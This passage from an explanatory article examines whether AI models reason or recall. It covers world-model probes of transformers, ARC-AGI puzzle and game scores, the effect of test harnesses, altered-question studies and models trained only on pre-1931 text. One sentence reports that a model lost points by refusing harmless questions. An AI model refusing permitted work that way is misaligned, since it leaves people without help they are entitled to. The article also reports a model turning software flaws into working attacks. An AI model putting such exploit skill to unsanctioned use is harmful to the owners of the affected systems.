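5. For each pair of orbits, measure how similar the copies' predictions are, and compare this with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state.

A hundred examples are consistent with many different predictions for the remaining cases. A model that uses Newtonian mechanics should give similar answers for two orbits in similar states, whichever dataset it has just been trained on. The transformer often gave different answers for such orbits, and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

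The team also fine-tuned the model to predict force. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems. This produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. With the oracle's predictions, the method produced Newton's law all five times.

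The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the oracle was given the masses and the transformer was given only positions. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so it can't be inferred from positions, however many are observed. The team reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to work out, but the formulas were still nonsense.

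Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to Othello, assigning arbitrary labels to boards. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal next moves, which are all that matter for predicting the next move. But training on the game had clearly taught it something about the board. After fine-tuning, it correctly identified which color was ahead 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that hadn't been trained on the game. These middling scores are compatible with Othello-GPT having an internal board, because a model can use a board to choose moves without relying on it when it learns an unrelated task from a hundred examples.

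### Did the test erase the physics?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and found this happening. During fine-tuning, the model lost its information about speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and relied on the constant masses. When the team used a linear probe without changing the weights, they recovered the inverse-square relation between force and distance.

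This is good evidence that Vafa's test underestimates what the model contains. But developers fine-tune models to adapt them to new jobs, so knowledge that disappears during fine-tuning is of limited use. Vafa and colleagues also point out that a probe can often read several different descriptions of the world from the same activations, so its success doesn't show which one the model uses. Finding that out requires an edit like those in the Othello and Manhattan experiments.

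### A set-up that yields the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suspected that the training set-up was at fault and made three changes to it. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network therefore started training with no information about which bins were neighbors, and even after training it represented their order only roughly. Liu's team first replaced the tokens with plain numbers. Small errors then built up until the predicted planets flew off or fell into the sun, so the team added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to correct for errors.

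The third change was to let the network see only the two most recent positions instead of a hundred. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. Suppose that, along one axis, it was at 9 and is now at 10. Without a force it would move to 11, so if it moves to 10.8, gravity accounts for the 0.2 difference. A network given only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse by geometry alone, so training strongly favors computing the gravitational pull.

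When the model was given two positions, a linear probe could read the force from its activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. With a hundred positions, this fell to about 0.9, but the probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998. The same architecture had learned to compute forces, as Newton did, in one case and to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, in the other. The Keplerian version made better long-range forecasts because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two by accuracy would therefore have discarded the one that computed the force.

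The result is narrower than Newton's achievement. Every simulated planet orbited a star with the same gravitational strength, so the network never had to learn how the pull depends on mass. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they had to know about force to probe for it. Still, they did not give the network the law, and the experiment shows that a transformer can learn to compute a force from positions alone.

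Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* that reading physical quantities more accurately from a model did not automatically make its long forecasts more reliable. Forecasts improved when the physics was used to generate them. In one experiment, a model received two images of a damped pendulum and predicted its next 400 positions. The typical error was 1.13 radians (about 65 degrees) when the model predicted image features and translated them into angles, but 0.04 radians when it calculated each step with learned equations of motion.

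### When conditions change

A model can predict accurately with the wrong rules because its training data rarely contains cases where the right and wrong rules give different predictions. An ellipse and an inverse-square force predict the same path for an undisturbed planet. But if a passing star briefly pulled hard on the planet, a network that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would predict poorly until it had enough positions from the new orbit. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions could adjust almost at once. Liu and colleagues speculate that models that learn the mechanism will predict better in unfamiliar conditions.

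The model trained on random walks through Manhattan had learned the map but could still get lost in situations that were rare in its training. The shortest-route model had learned much less, but the two did equally well on ordinary trips, where 99% of each model's routes were valid. When each turn had a one-in-ten chance of a detour, the random-walk model still produced only valid routes, while the shortest-route model failed on 92% of its trips.

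## New puzzles and reworded questions: telling reasoning from recall

In the Othello and Manhattan experiments, the researchers knew every game and taxi ride their models were trained on. Nobody outside the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude knows everything in those models' training data, so outsiders can't be sure whether a correct answer came from reasoning or from a web page in that data. Researchers can test this by writing tasks that cannot have been in the training data, or by changing a familiar task and checking whether the score changes.

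### A small puzzle with a new rule

The AI researcher François Chollet argued for testing AI systems on new tasks in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task, so a chess program's strength is little evidence of its intelligence. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

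With the paper he published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Here is a small puzzle in the same style, with G for gray and R for red:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
G....    R....       G....    G....       G..GG    ?
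G..G. -> R..G.       G.GGG -> G.RRR       ...GG -> ?
G....    R....       .....    .....       .G...    ?
```

The first example fits several rules. The shape that turns red could be the leftmost one, the tallest one or the one with the most squares. In the second example, the leftmost shape is also the tallest, but it stays gray. The shape with the most squares turns red both times, so the two-by-two block should turn red in the test grid.

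You only need to recognise shapes and count to solve this puzzle. Chollet limited the puzzles to knowledge that nearly everyone has from childhood, so that a system trained on a lot of text would have no advantage. The organisers also keep the test puzzles secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that now runs the tests, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version, and between them they solved every one.

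### Grid scores from 2020 to 2026

GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on the public practice puzzles, and it later released a different version.

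The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two members of the public with no special training had solved each puzzle. eWeek listed scores of 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2.

Smaller systems improved too. In the foundation's yearly competition, programs must work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes his entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model independently write programs to turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids, and run them to see whether they work. Another stage inspects the solutions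 and revises the answers.

The examples in a puzzle are therefore an imperfect verifier. In the puzzle above, a program that colors the leftmost shape red passes the first example but fails the second.

A system can do fairly well on these puzzles without training on much text. According to ARC Prize, the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. This supports Chollet's belief that the puzzles don't reward general knowledge. But it also means that a narrowly specialized system can get a respectable score, so a high score is weak evidence of general intelligence.

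### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player sees a grid and has some controls, but isn't told what the controls do or how to win. As in the heating-system test, the player can discover the rules only by trying the controls. Each game has several levels, and what a player learns on one helps with the next.

The score depends on how many actions the player uses as well as on winning. BestHub's *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4% on ARC‑AGI‑3* gives the formula for one level:

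score = min(1, (human actions ÷ AI actions)²)

If people need 20 actions and an AI needs 40, the AI scores 25%. If it needs 200, it scores 1%. Blindly trying everything therefore scores almost nothing, even if it eventually works.

ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI when it launched the games. The human score means that people could solve every game, not that each person solved them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs of human play that the average tester scored 48%.

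The next models did little better. The foundation studied 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

### What the model was allowed to remember

Part of this jump came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The foundation's standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

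OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning between steps and summarising the older part of the record when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and used about a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply that its official scores use one setup for every company so that comparisons are fair.

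The foundation then tested Astra both ways on games it had not published. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the version that keeps the reasoning a provider adapter. These are the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
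| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effort setting made almost no difference with the adapter, probably because the model no longer had to work out the game again before every move.

It's hard to see the 99.9% as cheating, because the adapter contains no hints about the games and a person playing a game can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard score is still useful because it shows how much Astra depends on the software around it. The model could choose what to write in its notes under the standard harness, but those notes were a poor substitute for its full reasoning. Later models have the same weakness. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score, 81.2%.

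At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing much more exploration than people, even in games it could win. Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes. In one game it recorded the location of the controls, the length of each colored bar, and the order in which to lengthen and shorten the bars.

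Astra finished a game knowing rules that it had discovered by acting and seeing what happened. Its weights did not change while it played, so by Sutton's standard it learned nothing. Frieder's agents recorded what they learned in ordinary files, listing confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. They scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with no training on the test games. These results counter Sutton's claim that language models can't learn from the consequences of their actions, at least within one game. They don't show whether an agent would still benefit from the experience after months of other work.

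### How much is practice?

The foundation called Astra's result a major milestone but did not claim that the model was artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Faisal reports that a successor, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for the first quarter of 2027 and will test whether AI can create new ideas rather than apply known ones.

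Another objection is that companies now train for these tests. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes laboratories tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic. A developer could generate a million puzzles in the same style and train on them, in which case the secret test puzzles would still be new but no longer out-of-distribution.

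Some results suggest that skill at the grids is fairly narrow. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 94.5% on the first version of the grids, 78.1% on the second and 5.81% on the games, and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview at 88.5%, 61.8% and 0.17%. A general ability to learn new rules should have carried over better, although a harness that discards reasoning may account for some of the drop.

Chollet's definition also requires counting the practice a system had before the test, but the foundation counts only actions within the game. Nobody can work out Astra's efficiency in Chollet's sense without knowing how many similar games it had practised on. The comparison with people has a similar problem, since many of the testers had probably played video games for years. The score does show that Astra can pick up the rules of an unseen game in this style very quickly. That takes more than recall,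 because the rules of a secret game aren't in the training data.

### Changing a familiar question

Three well-known papers from 2023 to 2025 tested language models on altered questions, reversed questions, or increasingly hard versions of a familiar puzzle. Those models are now obsolete, but people still cite the papers as evidence that language models don't reason.

Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts stated in one direction, such as that a certain person composed a certain piece of music. The models could complete the sentence in the same direction, but could not name the composer when given the piece. The researchers called this failure the reversal curse. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could usually name the actor Tom Cruise's mother, but often failed to name Cruise when given her name.

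The training objective explains this well, because it raises the probability of the words that came next and doesn't reward recalling earlier words from later ones. The curse applied to facts stored in the weights. A model could easily reverse a sentence in its prompt, so the problem was retrieval rather than logic. An agent with a search engine can now get around it, and a large corpus usually states well-known facts in both directions. A purely predictive model probably still has some of this weakness for obscure facts that its corpus states only once.

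The following year, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, published *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned school word problems into templates and swapped in new names and numbers. Scores varied between versions and generally fell when the numbers changed. They fell much further when the researchers added a detail that sounded relevant but wasn't. For example, when a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that some were smaller than average, several models subtracted the small ones from the total. The researchers concluded that models were copying patterns of reasoning from their training data. The evidence for this was stronger for the weaker models, because the scores of some of the best ones fell very little when only names and numbers changed.

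Apple researchers went further in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested models trained to reason at length. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The models solved small towers but failed completely above a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to reason less instead of more. The researchers took this as a sign that such models' reasoning has a basic limit.

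A reply by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author, identified two flaws in the test. The models had to write out every move, and at ten tokens a move, a tower of fifteen discs needs more than 300,000 tokens, more than the models could output. The researchers also marked the models wrong for not solving river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for a large tower, the models wrote one.

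Lawsen was right about both flaws, but they don't explain every failure. Solving ten discs takes only about 10,000 tokens by the same estimate, and some models already failed at that size. They also failed at small river crossings that did have solutions. It seems the models of 2025 knew the method for the tower but couldn't carry it out accurately for a thousand steps, a task in which many people would also lose their place.

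The strongest models now rarely make simple versions of these mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, includes text questions that require following a rule or tracking objects through a series of moves. Each question has variants with different names, details or order. On the mathematical and rule-following questions, GPT-6.2 Astra got all sixteen answers right for 98.3% of the groups of variants. The team found 132 cases where a model made an error in a simple text procedure, and 111 of them came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote down a different one.

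These procedures are much shorter than the solution to a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, so they don't prove that a model can write a thousand moves without error. An agent that can run code doesn't need to, because it can write a program that generates the moves.

Models still sometimes fail to account for what has changed in a question. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Typically, the question was a famous riddle with its key condition altered, and the model gave the textbook answer. You would expect this mistake from a surrogate of human text. But it accounts for only about 440 of nearly 59,000 answers, and many of the questions gave no opportunity for it.

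### Questions written after the training

Rewording can miss contamination, as Singh's experiment showed. A better check is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones. In 2024 a team at Scale AI did this for school arithmetic, matching a new set of problems to the public ones on features such as the number of steps. Some model families did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests memorisation, while the strongest models did about equally well on both sets.

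OpenAI made a similar check on computer security. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a version built from flaws of June to August 2026:

| Model | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

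Both models did far worse on the new flaws. Contamination could explain this, or the new flaws could be harder, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. But Astra solved seven times as many of the new flaws as Sol did, so its improvement wasn't just better memory of old ones. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Researchers can also restrict the training data instead of changing the questions, as some have done by training models only on text from before 1931.

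### Easy questions, sixteen times over

Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* from tasks that look too easy to be worth testing. They started with social media posts about absurd mistakes by leading models, sorted the mistakes into types and wrote new questions of each type. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colors of certain letters in a neon sign.

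A question had to be simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries. The team then wrote variants of each question that needed the same skill. They gave each original question to four people and kept only those that at least three solved. After further checks for ambiguity, 136 groups of four questions remained, 544 in all. The team keeps 432 of these private. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the team had written the questions.

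People answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, usually taking about a minute on each. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try across all 544 questions, so they seem to do better than a typical person. Neither the people nor the models had calculators or other tools. The team never asked anyone to answer the same question sixteen times, so we don't know how consistent people would be.

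When all sixteen answers in a group had to be correct, scores ranged from 18.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, with an average of 85.8% for the five best models. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right. A few failures were refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points by declining to answer harmless questions.

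The team picked questions that some model had already got wrong, so these scores don't measure how often models fail at ordinary requests. They are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes remain. Visual mistakes account for 73% of the wrong answers. The biggest groups are misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, at 31%, and miscounting objects, at 23%. Many answers were off by only one. An AI model assigned these causes, and a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases.

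Sometimes most models fail on the same picture. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once, and that variant accounted for 78 of the group's 89 wrong answers. The models could evidently handle that type of question, so something about that picture must have caused the errors.

More reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. When the team raised the effort setting of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its sixteen-answer score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. If a model has misread an image, the extra reasoning will usually start from the same wrong facts.

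People and models also find different things hard. On the team's larger initial set of questions, people did best on the visual ones, with 84%, and worst on mathematics and rule-following, with 76%. On the final questions, the models averaged 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on visual ones. So a manager who checks only the parts of a model's work that people find hard may miss errors in the parts people find easy, such as counting a row of boxes in a photograph.

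## Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier cannot have memorised a discovery made in 1935. If it makes the discovery anyway, it has produced something its training data did not contain. Researchers can check the answer against what people later found.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a demanding version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. A model would be trained on what people knew up to 1911, to see whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) summarises Philip Ball's article in *Nature* about teams that have tried something similar but have not yet come close to Einstein's success.

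The test checks whether a model can exceed its training data in the second sense, by producing knowledge that the data lacks. A current model was trained on thousands of explanations of relativity, so a good answer from it doesn't show that it could have worked out the theory. A fair question must also be one that could be answered from the old text. Nobody could have worked out from the newspapers of 1930 who would win the election of 1936. General relativity is a better choice because Einstein needed hardly any observations made after 1911 to develop it.

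### A model that stops in 1930

The largest model trained only on old text in April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, patents, scientific journals and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a second model, with the same design and the same amount of computation, on text from the modern web. Comparing the two separates the effect of the old text from the effect of the model's size.

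The team gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising each one was to the model, using the pretraining loss in bits divided by the length of the text. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of the rise must come from vocabulary, since the word *transistor* would surprise any reader from 1930, whatever the event. This result is therefore better evidence that talkie wasn't trained on later text than of how well it can forecast.

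In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern when they tested other historical models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia. Events from all periods were about equally surprising to Llama 3.1, a modern model, so later events aren't simply harder to describe.

The model talkie makes poor forecasts. Its answers describe a second world war as unlikely and a 2026 of steamships and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930*. It also makes up facts. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, asked it for an SVG, a modern image format, of a pelican riding a bicycle, and it replied that one had been generated in 1860.

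On tests of factual knowledge, talkie did worse than its modern twin. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect the rest comes from badly scanned text and the different mix of subjects in old books. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

The prose style of a test also affects how models score. Luo and colleagues took questions about the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene and had a modern model rewrite them in nineteenth-century prose. The change cut the lead of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, over talkie from 15 points to less than two. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while talkie's rose from 51.2% to 52.3%.

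### Python for a reader from 1930

Training only on old text also lets researchers test whether a model can learn something absent from its training data. No author in talkie's corpus was supposed to have seen a digital computer, let alone the programming language Python. Levine and colleagues put a few Python functions in the prompt as examples and then asked for new ones. They used the problems from OpenAI's test of Codex and allowed a hundred attempts at each.

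The vintage models improved slowly with size but did far worse than the modern models, which were trained on plenty of code. Every correct answer from the vintage models was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

The best answer was to a problem called decode_shift. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, going back to *a* after *z*. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, the function computes

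encoded letter = (original letter + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26. The letter *y* is number 24, so it becomes 29 mod 26, which is 3, or *d*. The task was to write the function that decodes the message. As Levine and colleagues show, talkie copied the encoder and changed the plus before the 5 to a minus, which is exactly right.

They think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the prompt already contained all but one character of the answer. If talkie understood nothing and merely miscopied that plus as a minus in 1% of its attempts, it would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one correct program in a hundred attempts. A stronger test would use many different ciphers and compare how often the model changes the right symbol with how often it makes some other change of the same size.

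### Michael Hla and the photoelectric effect

Machina Mirabilis, a project by independent researcher Michael Hla, focuses on physics and includes a model trained on text from before 1900. The model card for a second version, *GPT-1905*, published under the name mhla, lists 3.29 billion parameters and about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers. Its training text covers Max Planck's early work, but not special relativity or the photon, which Einstein introduced in 1905.

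Zhang reports that Hla described observations to the pre-1900 model and looked for signs of quantum mechanics or relativity in its replies. One observation was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which sounds a lot like photons. Usually it failed, producing plausible physics in the style of its sources that didn't explain how the observations fit together.

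Even the good answer is less impressive than it sounds. Isaac Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier, so the general idea was available in old books. What Einstein added was a quantity. Each packet of light carries an energy proportional to its frequency, so the fastest electrons leave the metal with energy

K = hf − W

where f is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant and W is the energy an electron needs to escape. The formula predicts that brighter light releases more electrons without making them faster, and that light below a certain frequency releases none. "Separate pulses" predicts neither. A modern reader who knows about photons supplies the missing part, much as A supplied the meaning of the octopus's replies.

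Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a sealed box cannot tell whether the box is standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space. Einstein's insight was to see that this mattered, so supplying the thought experiment removed much of the difficulty, but the model still failed.

### Later facts in old books

Temporal leakage occurs when text from after the cutoff gets into the training data. This can happen when an old novel has a modern introduction or a library records the wrong date for a book. Levine and colleagues' filters let some later text through, although they write that vintage models are free of contamination "by construction". An early version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. The final version can also produce a few facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the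 division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of post-1913 information into TypewriterLM, their own model with a 1913 cutoff, to misdated journals. Libraries often date a journal's volumes by the year the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s can be catalogued as Victorian. Information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 entered the training data this way.

They also measured how common such leaks were by asking historical models about 1,744 events and having a modern model mark the answers. To pass the strict standard, a model had to give the right year and add a correct fact that wasn't in the question. The chat version of talkie passed for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and none after it. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. So leakage seems rare, although the test probably missed some leaks, since the model recalled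 only about a third of what it was meant to learn. Even rare leakage could matter for Hassabis's test, because one page about curved spacetime in the training data might be enough to invalidate a success.

Scanning errors, by contrast, make models look worse. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes creates new leaks by inserting modern facts into the old text.

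Modern models also help turn a vintage model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then to earn higher scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finally on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues report that Hla's pre-1900 chat model learned from answers written by a modern model. A teacher or judge model whose training data covers relativity may favor answers that happen to sound like it, even without instructions to do so.

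Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing only answers made from the words of a pre-1913 passage, plus common words such as *the* and *this*. They still used Claude to write some of the questions. The base model would be cleaner for a test of discovery, but it is harder to question.

### Too small to be Einstein

The training corpus for talkie is less than 1% of the size of the one DeepSeek used for its larger 2026 model. On easy school science questions, Luo and colleagues measured 55.8% for talkie's base model, compared with 50.8% for the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, and 77.4% for Qwen3-4B. GPT-2 was too weak for anyone to expect it to find a new law of physics, so the failure of a model at roughly its level is little evidence about whether training on text can lead to discoveries.

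The modern twin's training data presumably covers general relativity, so researchers could give the twin the elevator thought experiment and ask it to work out the consequences. If it can't explain a theory it was trained on, talkie's failure to invent that theory has more to do with weak reasoning than with the theory's novelty.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Varnum et al., 2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest historical models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far less capable than the models of late 2026, and the supply of text from before 1931 is fixed.

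Another limit is that these corpora are almost entirely in English, while Einstein published his main papers on relativity in German. Luo's corpus includes the papers of the Royal Society, but they make up only 0.13% of its tokens. A serious attempt at Hassabis's test would need the German physics journals.

### Could the data of 1911 have led to relativity?

A larger model might run into a different problem. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that current language models are "structurally incapable" of inventing general relativity. He draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of inference. Deduction is working out what follows from a rule. Induction is finding a rule that fits many cases. Abduction is inventing an explanation for something puzzling, as when you see a wet street and guess that it rained.

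Zahavy says that induction could not have produced Einstein's axioms. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had little to correct, because Newton's theory made almost no errors. Its one known failure was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Experiments had also shown that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it to about one part in a billion, but this was consistent with Newton's theory, where it was a coincidence.

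Deduction couldn't have supplied the axioms either, since it starts from them. Zahavy argues that Einstein found them by imagining what a falling person would feel, and that a model that has only read text has no physical experience to draw on. He proposes giving AI simulated worlds in which it can act, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable.

The history of special relativity supports him on one point. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists kept the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the motion. A model trained on physics texts up to 1904 would encounter Lorentz's explanation many times, and would repeat it if it imitated those texts well.

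The claim that there was nothing to correct is true of a model trained on planetary positions, but much less true of one trained on physicists' writing, which contained a glaring conflict. James Clerk Maxwell's equations give light a fixed speed, which doesn't fit with Newton's absolute time. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find this conflict, much as it finds a bug in a program, but says finding a fault is easier than knowing what to replace.

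Another reply is that a learner could look for simplicity instead of smaller errors. General relativity turns the apparent coincidence that inertial and gravitational mass are equal into a consequence of one principle. Zahavy answers that the theory looks simple only in hindsight, and that a system looking for short explanations might have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan and stopped. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) defines a formal score for how well a theory fits principles that experiments have already confirmed. Calculated from the physics of 1900, the score would have counted heavily against general relativity. By 1915, after the success of special relativity, the score would have favored the theory. But such a score can only rank theories that have already been proposed.

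In January 2026, Zahavy also used the ARC-AGI grids as an example of abduction, because each puzzle has too few examples for statistics and no stated rule. GPT-6.2 now solves nearly all of the second version, so by his own description models can make at least small abductive leaps. His remaining objection is that the grids don't require imagining a physical experience, but it isn't clear that an AI needs to discover things the way Einstein did.

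Zahavy concedes that a current model, if given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. Einstein had his idea about falling observers in 1907 and published it well before the end of 1911, the cutoff for Hassabis's test, so a complete corpus would include the step that Zahavy considers out of reach. The model would still have to find that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, and then find the equations. That would be new knowledge by any reasonable standard, but it wouldn't settle whether models can make such leaps. A cutoff before 1905 would test that better, provided that nobody tells the model about Einstein's elevator thought experiment.

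According to Zhang, Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist who worked on the experiment with simulated orbits, doesn't think current models can get from sparse data to a general theory of the world. But he calls an AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026 a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. The AI still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Zahavy could accept all of this, because he limits his own proposal to the physical sciences.

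### Later discoveries and false ones

Researchers can run a similar test on modern models using results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched an answer in a test set from after the model's cutoff.

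The models made discoveries, and they made more when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate explains why. If 200 of 1,000 observations are of things seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next will be of something new. A well-calibrated model trained on such data learns to give a similar share of its probability to statements it has never seen.

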